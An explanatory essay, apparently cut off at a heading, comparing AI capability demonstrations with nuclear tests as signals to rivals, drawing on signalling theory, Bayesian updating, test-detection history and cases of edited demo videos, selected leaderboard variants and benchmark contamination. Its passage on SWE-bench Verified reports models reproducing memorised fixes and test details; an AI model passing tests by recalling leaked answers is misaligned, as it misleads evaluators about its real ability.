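# Why AI capability demonstrations are weaker signals than nuclear tests

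## What makes a demonstration convincing to a rival?

A nuclear test is the detonation of a nuclear device, usually to find out whether a design works. Other governments watch for these detonations and learn from them about the state responsible. Companies and governments that develop artificial intelligence (AI) demonstrate their systems by publishing test scores, releasing videos, entering contests, announcing scientific results and selling products. Their rivals have to decide how much of this to believe and how to respond.

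A demonstration is any deliberate display of a capability to an audience. AI demonstrations, or at least some of them, may be weaker signals than nuclear tests, meaning that a rival should change its mind less after watching one. One reason is that a video is much easier to fake than an atomic explosion, though the evidence from nuclear tests can be disputed too. "Weaker" is hard to define more precisely without some ideas from economics, international relations and probability theory.

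The AI demonstrations relevant to rivalry between states mostly involve frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given date. Developers often support their claims about such a model with its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Part of that score may come from the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test.

### Costly signals and indices

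A signal is an action or statement meant to change what an observer believes about the sender. Statements are the easiest signals to send, and a rival has good reason to discount them, because a sender who lacks a capability can claim it in the same words as one who has it. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted signals with indices, which are evidence that observers believe because the sender cannot easily manipulate it. Snyder explained in the profile *Robert Jervis* (2000) that an index is hard to fake either because faking it would be too burdensome or because it is tied to the actor's basic nature.

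The economist Michael Spence distinguished these two reasons in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). He adopted Jervis's terms but reserved "index" for attributes a person cannot choose to alter, such as age, and "signal" for those a person can change at some cost, such as education. He then worked out when a costly signal is informative.

His example is a labour market with two kinds of worker whom the employer cannot tell apart. Less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Education does not change these values, but it costs the two groups different amounts. Counting effort as well as money, *y* units cost a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who bought *y\** units would be left with 2 − *y\**, and so will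 not buy them if this is below the 1 he would earn without them. A more productive worker would be left with 2 − *y\**/2, and will buy them if this is above 1. Both conditions hold for any *y\** between 1 and 2, and the employer can then sort the workers perfectly by their schooling.

The sorting depends on the difference in cost between the groups. If education cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing, however expensive it was. So a useful costly signal is one that observers believe because sending it would be too expensive for a sender without the claimed quality.

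Spending billions of dollars on a data centre is good evidence that a company has money, but only indirect evidence that it has a capable model, because a company with mediocre researchers pays about the same for its chips as a company with excellent ones. Spence made the general point about jobs. A characteristic can be informative for one type of work and useless for another, because it may be easier to acquire for people with the ability the first requires, while the ability the second requires makes no difference.

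He also left reputation out of the model because job seekers enter the market too rarely to build one. States and AI companies, however, make claims to much the same audience year after year. A sender caught exaggerating may be trusted less later, so even an unsupported announcement from a sender with a good record deserves some weight.

Most work on costly signals in international relations concerns what a state wants and whether it would fight for it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for leaders to make these signals credible. They can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or they can tie their own hands by creating a situation in which domestic audiences will punish them for backing down. In his model leaders never bluff with either method, though he conceded that some real cases do not follow this logic. Slantchev (2005), in *Military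 Coercion in Interstate Crises*, found that leaders can bluff in a model where mobilisation both costs money and raises the chance of winning a war. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two mechanisms to Fearon's pair and tested all four in experiments. For three of them, a costly signal was more credible than a free one only when the cost was high.

A display of capability does not fit the idea of a costly signal very well. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which has applied costly signalling to AI, defines such signals by what the sender would lose by failing to keep a promise or carry out a threat. A state that sets off a bomb has not promised anything. Observers believe it has a bomb because a state without one could not have produced the explosion, or could have faked it only at absurd expense and with a large risk of exposure.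 A good demonstration of capability is therefore close to being an index.

Even an index persuades only people who accept the link between the evidence and what it is supposed to indicate. Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), gives the example of social unrest inside a rival state. To an official who thinks that governments start wars to distract their own citizens, unrest is an index of aggression that the rival is unlikely to have manufactured. An official who does not hold that theory will find unrest unreliable as evidence. Similarly, two observers can agree that a benchmark score is genuine but disagree about whether it has anything to do with the ability they care about.

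### How far evidence should move a belief

Spence described an employer's learning as a passage from prior to posterior. These are the terms of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in odds. Let *C* be the claim that a rival has some capability and *E* the evidence:

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\text{not } C \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

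The odds that a claim is true after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has the capability, which is odds of 0.25. The observer then sees strong evidence, which would appear with probability 0.95 if the rival had the capability and 0.001 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 950, so the odds rise to 237.5 and the observer should be about 99.6% sure. Weak evidence, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, has a likelihood ratio of 3 and would raise the odds only to 0.75, or a probability of about 43%. A sceptic who began at 2% would reach about 95% on the strong evidence and just under 6% on the weak.

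A capable rival would produce either kind of evidence with about the same probability, 0.95 versus 0.9. Nearly all of the difference in the strength of the evidence comes from how likely each kind is to appear when the rival is *not* capable. An observer judging a demonstration should therefore worry less about how impressive it looks and more about what else could have produced it.

Accumulating weak evidence helps if the pieces are independent. Seven independent pieces, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would together outweigh the single strong one. But seven videos from one company's press office are far from independent, because any flattering choices made in the first were probably repeated in the rest.

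The numbers are invented, so they are not evidence about nuclear tests or AI. Someone who thinks AI demonstrations are weaker signals has to show that incapable senders could often produce them. How often they could will vary a great deal with the demonstration and with the claim it is meant to support. A benchmark score might have a likelihood ratio in the hundreds for "this model can solve problems of this type" and a ratio close to 1 for "this model would help its owner win a war".

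Real officials do not update like this. Yarhi-Milo studied more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to see how American officials under Presidents Carter and Reagan judged Soviet intentions, and how British officials judged those of Nazi Germany. The theory of costly signals ought to do well on intentions, but the records fitted better with a theory of selective attention. In that theory, leaders rely on their own expectations and on vivid information, such as their impression of an opponent they have met, and may overlook costly signals altogether. Intelligence agencies instead tended to give priority to counting weapons. If the same habits apply to AI, which would need checking, a head of government could give a striking video more weight than its likelihood ratio warrants and give almost none to a table of careful test results.

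### Four questions for comparing demonstrations

Nobody can look up the likelihood ratio of a real demonstration, but answering four concrete questions provides much of the same information. The questions also cover what happens after the display.

1. Can the sender fake the demonstration or select it? Selection is the subtler problem. A developer who runs a system a hundred times and releases only the best run has shown something that really happened, and viewers may still come away with a badly wrong idea of how the system usually performs.

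2. Can outsiders check it unaided, meaning with their own instruments and without the sender's permission? Seismic and fallout evidence can give them that chance with a nuclear test. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, stresses how opaque AI is by comparison: companies keep models and training data to themselves, and even the engineers who built a model have difficulty tracing how it reached a given output.

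3. Does the demonstration reveal the method? A sender that fears imitation will hold back details, and these may be just the details that would have convinced a doubter. CSET notes the tension between openness for the sake of signalling and the demands of security, and Lonergan thinks that opacity and the incentives for secrecy make AI capabilities especially hard to brandish.

4. How long does the advantage last once rivals have seen it? A government deciding whether to give way will care about the balance of capabilities next year as well as on the day of the display. If it expects to have the same thing in six months, it may simply wait.

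How much a rival should believe a demonstration depends on how easily it could be faked and whether outsiders can check it. The sender stands to lose more if the demonstration leaks its method or if rivals can copy the capability quickly, which may make it unwilling to give a convincing one.

### Capability and intent

A rival may be quite sure that the sender can do something but have no idea whether it would. Evidence about one question sometimes bears on the other. According to one theory that Yarhi-Milo tested, states infer intentions from armaments, so a sharp cut in forces counts as evidence of peaceful aims. AI capabilities provide less evidence of intentions. Lonergan compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology, and notes that the same tools can speed up both attack and defence in computer networks. It may also be unclear whose intentions matter. Private companies lead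 much of the innovation, and CSET warns that their motives may differ from those of the state where they are headquartered. A foreign defence ministry could easily mistake a commercial product launch for a sign of the state's intentions.

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by convincing it that it would lose more than it would gain. Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982), separated the rival's belief about how much the punishment would hurt from its belief about how likely the punishment is. Proof of capability supports the first belief but does little to establish the second. The rival must also understand the threat as the sender does. Japan's leaders were sure that the United States would fight if they attacked Pearl Harbor, but many of them expected a limited war followed by a settlement that would leave Japan in control of East Asia. Lonergan, following the strategist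 Thomas Schelling, adds that the rival must also believe it will escape punishment if it complies.

Reassurance means persuading a rival that the sender will not use its capability against them. This depends almost entirely on what the rival believes about the sender's intent. Proof of capability does not reassure the rival by itself, and may well make reassurance harder by giving the rival more to worry about.

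Provocation occurs when a rival speeds up, arms or attacks because of what it saw. The rival must have some belief in the capability and some fear of how the sender might use it, though the fear can be mistaken. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) starts from the lack of any authority above states, which makes it hard even for satisfied states to reach goals they share. In Snyder's summary of the dilemma, whatever one state does to make itself safer leaves others less safe, and they respond in kind. The dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking, and most of all when each side can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. It therefore seems severe for AI tools that serve both purposes.

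These responses do not all require the same degree of belief. Suppose the illustrative observer is tempted by an action worth 6 to it, which a capable sender would certainly punish by inflicting a loss of 10. After the weak evidence, the observer puts the chance of capability at 43%, so it expects to lose 4.3 and goes ahead. After the strong evidence, it expects to lose nearly 10 and holds back. But if it thought the sender had only an even chance of carrying out the threat, the expected loss would fall to about 5 and it would go ahead. Now suppose the observer could also spend 3 on a crash programme that would save it a loss of 10 if the sender is capable. At its original estimate of 20%, the expected saving is only 2, so the programme is not worthwhile. At 43%, the expected saving rises to 4.3, so it is. With these numbers, both demonstrations set off a race, but only the strong one can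 deter the action, and only if the observer thinks the sender is likely enough to carry out the threat.

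## What does a nuclear test prove, and to whom?

An underground nuclear explosion shakes rock thousands of kilometres away. One in the atmosphere produces sound too low for people to hear and releases radioactive debris that the wind carries away. Other governments can record these effects without the tester's permission, and sometimes without its knowledge. How closely a test fits Jervis's concept of an index depends on the size of the explosion and on what the observer wants to conclude from it.

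### Detecting a test from outside

Most countries now have access to a shared network for detecting nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, and the organisation preparing to enforce it, the CTBTO in Vienna, collects measurements from around the world for the states that have signed. The treaty has never entered into force. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), it has 179 parties, but nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, including the United States and China.

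The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the planned size of the network as 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025, the organisation had certified 293 stations and 14 laboratories.

| Type of station | What it detects | Certified | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Shock waves through the ground | 45 | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic | The same, to refine estimates | 110 | 120 |
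| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the ocean | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 73 | 80 |

Seismometers can show that something exploded and roughly where. An explosion pushes outward on the rock around it and makes strong compressional waves, while in an earthquake blocks of rock slide past each other, which usually makes stronger shear waves. But seismometers cannot easily tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) compared hundreds of blasts of known size and found no systematic difference between the strongest signals that chemical and nuclear explosions can produce. Radioactive gas or debris, if any escapes, confirms that the explosion was nuclear.

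A state could imitate the seismic signal of a small nuclear test with ordinary explosives, but it would have to bury the whole charge and set it off at once. Mining and construction companies fire their charges in sequence, and Khalturin and colleagues found that these blasts typically register 1.5 to 2 magnitude units below the most efficient explosion of the same size. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so a mine blast looks like a single buried charge at least a hundred times smaller. In 1993 the United States fired about 1,000 tonnes of chemical explosive in one underground shot. Imitating a 20-kiloton nuclear test would take something like 20,000 tonnes, and the explosion would release no radioactivity.

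The CTBTO says its network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. In February, the CTBTO (2026) said the network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The network also needs some cooperation from the countries that host its stations. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told Chernenko in the Russian interview *It Worries Me When States Allow a Return to Nuclear Testing* that Russia hosts 32 of the facilities and still sends in their data, although it withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty in 2023. A host could cut off its own stations, but the waves from a large test would still reach stations in other countries.

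### From magnitude to yield

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, given in kilotons of TNT. Seismologists estimate it from the body-wave magnitude *m*<sub>b</sub>, which they calculate from waves that travel through the Earth's interior:

$$m_b = a + b\log_{10}Y$$

Here *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* are constants that seismologists fit to explosions of known size at a particular site. For the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, Khalturin and colleagues quote *a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75. For explosions below the water table at the Nevada Test Site they quote *a* = 3.92 and *b* = 0.81. Turning the formula round gives the yield:

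$$Y = 10^{(m_b-a)/b}$$

A seismic magnitude of 5.0 implies a yield of 5.4 kilotons at Semipalatinsk but 21.5 kilotons at Nevada, about four times as much. Evernden and Marsh (1987) attribute the difference to variations in the Earth's crust and upper mantle. Seismic waves from Nevada, which is in a tectonically active region, lose more of their strength on the way to the instruments.

This mattered during the Cold War. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, a 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and it stalled in the Senate under President Reagan amid arguments over Soviet cheating. A legal test of exactly 150 kilotons has a magnitude of about 6.1 by the Semipalatinsk formula. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get roughly 470 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet Union had tested at about three times the limit.

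The same difference once made a fairly accurate claim look like a lie. In 1960 Soviet negotiators in Geneva reported that a chemical explosion of 660 tonnes had produced as strong a seismic signal as a 5-kiloton explosion would have in the conditions of the first American underground test, in Nevada. The American physicist Albert Latter refused to accept this because the Soviet side gave no details that would confirm it. Khalturin and colleagues, who tell the story, think the Soviet report is understandable now that seismologists know how much the two sites differ. By the two formulas, a 660-tonne explosion at Semipalatinsk should register like one of about 3 kilotons in Nevada, which mostly supports their view. Latter's caution was still reasonable without those details.

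### The Soviet test of August 1949

The Soviet leaders did not want anyone abroad to notice their first nuclear test, on 29 August 1949, so it was not a demonstration. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified American documents on the episode, writes that they wanted to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work. They did not know that the United States had a system for detecting tests.

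In 1949 the US system for detecting distant nuclear explosions from their debris had only just begun to operate. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, had dismissed the idea of collecting debris a thousand miles from an explosion as nonsense. *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, in *Invention & Technology*, reports that American tests in the Pacific in 1948 showed it could work. By the spring of 1949 the US Air Force was flying weather planes out of Alaska with paper filters that trapped particles from the air.

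On 3 September one of these planes, on its way from Japan to Alaska, picked up radioactivity at four times the alert level. This was weak evidence on its own, because the system had raised 111 earlier alerts and all of them had natural causes. Better evidence came from Tracerlab, a small company working for the Air Force. Its scientists dissolved the filter, separated out several radioactive isotopes and measured how fast each was decaying, which let them calculate the date each had formed. Matching dates meant an explosion, because a bomb creates its fission products in an instant, while a reactor builds them up over a long period. Tracerlab's estimate of the time of the explosion was off by one hour.

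The US Navy found traces in rainwater, and British aircraft also collected samples. John Manley, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalled that by 14 September 95% of the experts analysing the data were convinced that it came from a bomb and not, for instance, a reactor accident.

Officials further from the laboratories took longer to be convinced. On 9 September the director of the CIA, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave President Truman what Burr calls a carefully worded report, which listed an atomic explosion in Asia as the first hypothesis but left the cause uncertain. Eleven days later, CIA analysts who had no part in the detection work were still repeating an old estimate that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. Truman announced the test on 23 September but never quite believed that the Soviet Union had a working bomb. After he left office,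 when it had already exploded at least three, he told a reporter, in Time's *Of A-Bombs & Squirrel Heads*, "I am not convinced the Russians have achieved the know-how" to make a bomb work.

Truman had announced only "an atomic explosion", and someone could accept that a device had gone off while doubting that its makers could build dependable weapons. Still, the test was strong evidence, and it should have moved even someone who had thought Soviet engineers were years behind. Truman's doubts fit Yarhi-Milo's finding that leaders rely heavily on their own expectations.

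The United States and Britain held the samples, and Truman did not explain how his government knew about the Soviet test, so most other countries had to take his word for it. The Soviet government did not admit to the test and implied that it had had the bomb since 1947. The New Zealand Press Association's *Grave Doubts Held* reported that sources in Washington suspected propaganda. The sources were right, but the detection flights had not been running in 1947, so flight records could not disprove the date. Outsiders therefore heard a true claim that the Soviet Union had the bomb and a false one about when it got it, and most could not tell which was true.

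### What fallout reveals about the device

Analysts can also learn about the bomb itself from its debris. In 1949 they used the amount of debris collected, along with weather records, to estimate a yield of around 20 kilotons. They determined from the debris's composition that the device was a plutonium bomb much like the one dropped on Nagasaki, and the resemblance suggested espionage.

Four years later, in August 1953, the Soviet leader Georgi Malenkov declared that the United States had no monopoly on the hydrogen bomb, and a test followed within days. A group at Los Alamos checked his claim by analyzing the fallout, which revealed the general type of the device. It did use fusion, the process that gives a hydrogen bomb its power, but its design was different from the one the United States had tested in 1952 and had much less potential. Its yield was about 400 kilotons, against 10.4 megatons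 for the American device. Malenkov's claim was true in a sense, but a rival who knew only that the Soviet Union had "the hydrogen bomb" would have overestimated what it could do.

Open-air tests convinced rivals partly by giving away secrets. *Invention & Technology* suggests that the Soviet Union was willing to move its tests underground after the 1963 treaty because it had already lost too many secrets to American debris analysts. If an underground test leaks nothing, rivals learn less about the design, but they also lose most of their ability to check what kind of device it was.

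North Korea's announcement in January 2016 that it had tested a hydrogen bomb illustrates this problem. Seismologists measured a magnitude of about 5, as in the example above. Neither formula was made for North Korean geology, but both give yields typical of early fission bombs, so many outside experts doubted the claim. They could not rule out a small device that made some use of fusion, because seismic waves carry information about how much energy an explosion released but very little about how the bomb produced it. The energy estimate is also uncertain. Patton and Randall (2014), in *On the Transportability of Ms Versus Yield Relationships*, noted that for North Korea's earlier tests, a method based on surface waves gave yields about twice those from body waves.

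### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

Detection is least reliable for small explosions, and in 2026 the United States and China publicly disputed whether one had taken place. On 6 February a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. China called the charge groundless and said that the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

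The evidence the United States made public was a magnitude 2.75 seismic event, recorded by a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles away. Another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". But Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors for nuclear tests, told NPR that although the mix of waves was consistent with an explosion, the signal was weak and came from a single station, so the event might have been natural (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

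The CTBTO first said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, and a Chinese ambassador cited that statement in denying the accusation (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). On 17 February the CTBTO added that its network had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart and both far below the 500-tonne level, and that it could not determine their cause from these data alone. The first statement was weak support for the denial, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a network that cannot reliably identify explosions below 500 tonnes would probably have found nothing conclusive whether or not China had set off a very small one.

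A magnitude of 2.75 gives a yield of about 5 tonnes with the Semipalatinsk formula and 36 tonnes with the Nevada one. Both figures are very rough, because seismologists did not derive either formula from explosions this small or from Lop Nur, the Chinese test site. DiNanno also alleged that China had used decoupling, exploding the device inside a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies which found that decoupling in hard rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. If China did use it, the true yield could be anywhere from about 100 to 1,400 tonnes. The faint signal is therefore compatible with the American account, but also with a much smaller explosion or a minor earthquake.

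Attempts to find better public evidence have had little success. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of one part of the site from before and after the alleged test and saw no significant change, but note that a test could have taken place elsewhere or left no visible trace. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the CTBTO's recordings again with a more sensitive method that looks for signals resembling those of known earlier events. He found 30 probable events in the region over three days, where the official bulletin listed one. Most occurred during the day, which suggested mining or other industry, and he did not identify any of them as a nuclear test.

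The public evidence does not prove the accusation. American intelligence agencies may have other information, but anyone without access to it has to decide how far to trust the accuser, much as other countries did in 1949. The treaty would allow inspectors to visit a suspected site, but only once it enters into force. About 250 experts rehearsed such an inspection in Namibia in 2026. On 30 September, the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its ability to detect low-yield tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

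### From an explosion to a usable weapon

A test that rivals detect clearly is excellent evidence that the tester can make a nuclear device explode. It is weaker evidence that the tester has a weapon, which must be small and sturdy enough to be carried by an aircraft or missile, and weaker still that it has many. Within weeks of the 1949 Soviet test, US Air Force intelligence estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States and return home. Burr writes that this estimate had little to do with the real situation. The Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. American analysts had underestimated the Soviet programme before the test and overestimated it afterwards.

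Eisenhower's officials had no agreed way to judge whether a Soviet test device could be made into a deliverable weapon. American scientists had studied the Soviet tests closely, but the officials still disagreed about Soviet thermonuclear weapons. Time reported that one official said flatly that the Soviet Union could deliver the most destructive weapon ever devised to targets in the United States, while Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, doubted that it had such a bomb "in droppable form".

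Rivals can also believe in an arsenal without a test. Israel has never acknowledged a nuclear test or confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, yet other governments generally assume that it does. The major powers now depend on indirect evidence too. The United States last tested in 1992 and China's last official test was in 1996, so neither has given the other a full-scale demonstration of any warhead it has designed since. The United States maintains its weapons with computer simulations and with experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. Outsiders can verify much less of this than they could of an explosion, but they do not conclude that the weapons have stopped working, because they know the record of more than a thousand American tests and can see the missiles and submarines.

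A test also doesn't show what its maker intends to do. In April 1950, more than six months after the scientists had established from the debris what happened at Semipalatinsk, the CIA was still trying to estimate whether the bomb made a direct Soviet attack more likely.

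## Can an AI demonstration be staged or selected?

A developer may be able to make an AI system look better than it is just by editing a video, whereas a state faking a large nuclear test would have to bury thousands of tonnes of explosive. Selective presentation is probably a bigger problem than outright staging. A developer can run a real system many times and publish the best attempt, choose a test that favours the system, or add software that does part of the task. These methods are harder to object to because they all start from something the system really did.

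### Staged displays

In December 2023 Google released a video in which Gemini, its new family of AI models, appeared to chat with someone drawing pictures and moving objects in front of a camera. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reported that Gemini had not been responding to voice or video. Google had given it still frames from the footage and typed prompts. In a footnote, Google disclosed only that it had reduced the delays and shortened the outputs. Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* described this as an understatement at best. Robison's *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (2023) reported that a Google vice-president still called the video "completely real". Her claim had some basis, since Gemini did produce the answers and Google explained its method in a blog post published at the same time. But as evidence that Gemini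 could watch and listen, the video had a likelihood ratio of about 1, because Google could have made the same video whether or not Gemini had those abilities.

Tesla showed its Optimus humanoid robots to a live audience in October 2024. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla Optimus Bots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024), which relied on unnamed sources, the robots walked on their own, but employees elsewhere oversaw many of their interactions with guests. Tesla did not advertise this, though Fortune (2025) reports that at least one robot told guests, "Today, I'm assisted by a human". A year later Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the movements in a video of an Optimus practising martial arts were "AI, not tele-operated". That may well be true, but viewers cannot tell from the video.

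In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems", from a set of hard questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces the claim to an accurate post, which joked that GPT-5 had "solved" a problem by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Nobody had staged anything, but Weil's version left out the joke. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems, called it "a dramatic misrepresentation", because "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a solution. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, reports that Weil's post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

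Like Malenkov's hydrogen bomb, the Erdős solutions existed but were less than the announcement implied. A rival could also have made the opposite mistake and concluded that AI was bad at mathematics. By July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) was crediting a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with solving longstanding open problems such as the cycle double cover conjecture.

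### The best of many attempts

How much a genuine success proves depends on how many failures the developer left out. If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then in *n* attempts

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

A viewer who does not know how many attempts were made learns almost nothing about a system's reliability from one filmed success. A system that works 2% of the time is useless for most purposes, but given 100 attempts, it has about an 87% chance of producing at least one success to film. A system that works 90% of the time, filmed once, has a 90% chance of succeeding. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.867, or about 1.04, so an observer who thought there was a 20% chance that the system was reliable should raise that estimate to just under 21% after seeing the success.

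If the observer knew that the developer had made only one attempt, the ratio would be 0.90/0.02, or 45, and the 20% would rise to 92%. With ten attempts, the ratio would be about 5. If the developer of the reliable system also makes 100 attempts and keeps the best, its chance of success rises to almost 1, but the ratio rises to only 1.15.

A single success is much better evidence that a system can do a task at all than that it can do it reliably, since a system without the ability would fail however often its developer tried. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes the same point, that a completed task puts a lower bound on what a system can do. Sometimes the lower bound is all that matters. A hacker can usually tell whether an attack worked and discard the failures, so a software flaw is just as dangerous if it took a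 thousand runs to find, as one did with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Reliability matters more for an autonomous drone, because an army cannot discard its failures so easily.

Performing live helps because the audience sees any failures. Two live successes in a row would give a likelihood ratio of about 2,000 with the same numbers. But a live demonstration can still be staged, as Tesla's event was.

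Nuclear states have much less room to choose which results others see. Each attempt uses up a device, and foreign instruments will probably record all but the smallest explosions. No state can set off a hundred bombs and reveal only the best result, although a test that failed almost completely might go unnoticed.

### Choosing the test, and knowing the answers

Developers often choose which benchmarks to report and which version of a model to enter, so benchmark results can be selective even though they cover many tasks rather than a single flattering example.

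Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, was the most influential public ranking of AI models in early 2025. Visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores similar to those of chess players. On the usual version of this scale, the probability that model A beats model B depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(s_B-s_A)/400}}$$

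A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes.

In April 2025 Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. A different version did well on Chatbot Arena. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised its entry "to optimize for human preference". Meta had partly disclosed this in its launch announcement, also posted by Willison, which attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". When LMArena ranked the downloadable version, it placed below several older rivals, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, which quotes a user who found it in 32nd place. It was still a respectable model, and Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models that the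 research group was tracking at its release.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before launching Llama 4. Each score reflects both a model's quality and some luck in the voting, so a developer that tests several variants and publishes only the highest score will, on average, publish one that is too high. To see whether this matters in practice, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097.

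LMArena disputed much of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the company noted that the margins of error for the two identical entries overlapped. It calculated that picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes would add only about 11 points, and that new votes would then gradually remove this advantage. It also objected to a simulation in the paper, whose results depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. The simulation is hard to use in any case, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, as several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard.

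The overlapping margins do not refute the complaint, since a developer that keeps its highest score benefits from chance variation. But LMArena seems to be right that luck alone adds little to a score. The margins of roughly 20 points in the experiment imply a standard error of about 10. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average, enough to raise its expected share of the votes against an equal model from 50% to 53%. The larger worry is that a developer will tailor a model to the voters. LMArena welcomes testing that helps developers find their best model, which is reasonable as long as they release that model. Its policy of September 2025 still lets developers test several variants before release, but it marks the resulting scores as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

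A developer can also benefit, even unintentionally, from a test whose answers are already public. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a fault and writes a fix, which must then pass tests that the model has not seen. But the human programmers' fixes are online, where developers collect much of their training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem's wording, for at least some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the identification number. OpenAI had become suspicious after its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered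 almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the description never mentioned, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

The same audit found errors that made models look worse. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model had failed to solve consistently and judged 59.4% of them seriously flawed, often because the tests rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model with no inside knowledge would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and nobody could tell from that score alone whether leaked answers had raised it more than faulty tests had lowered it.

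OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were also broken. If the estimate is right, the leading model must have passed some broken tasks, perhaps because some had tests too lax to catch an incomplete fix.

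### The software around the model

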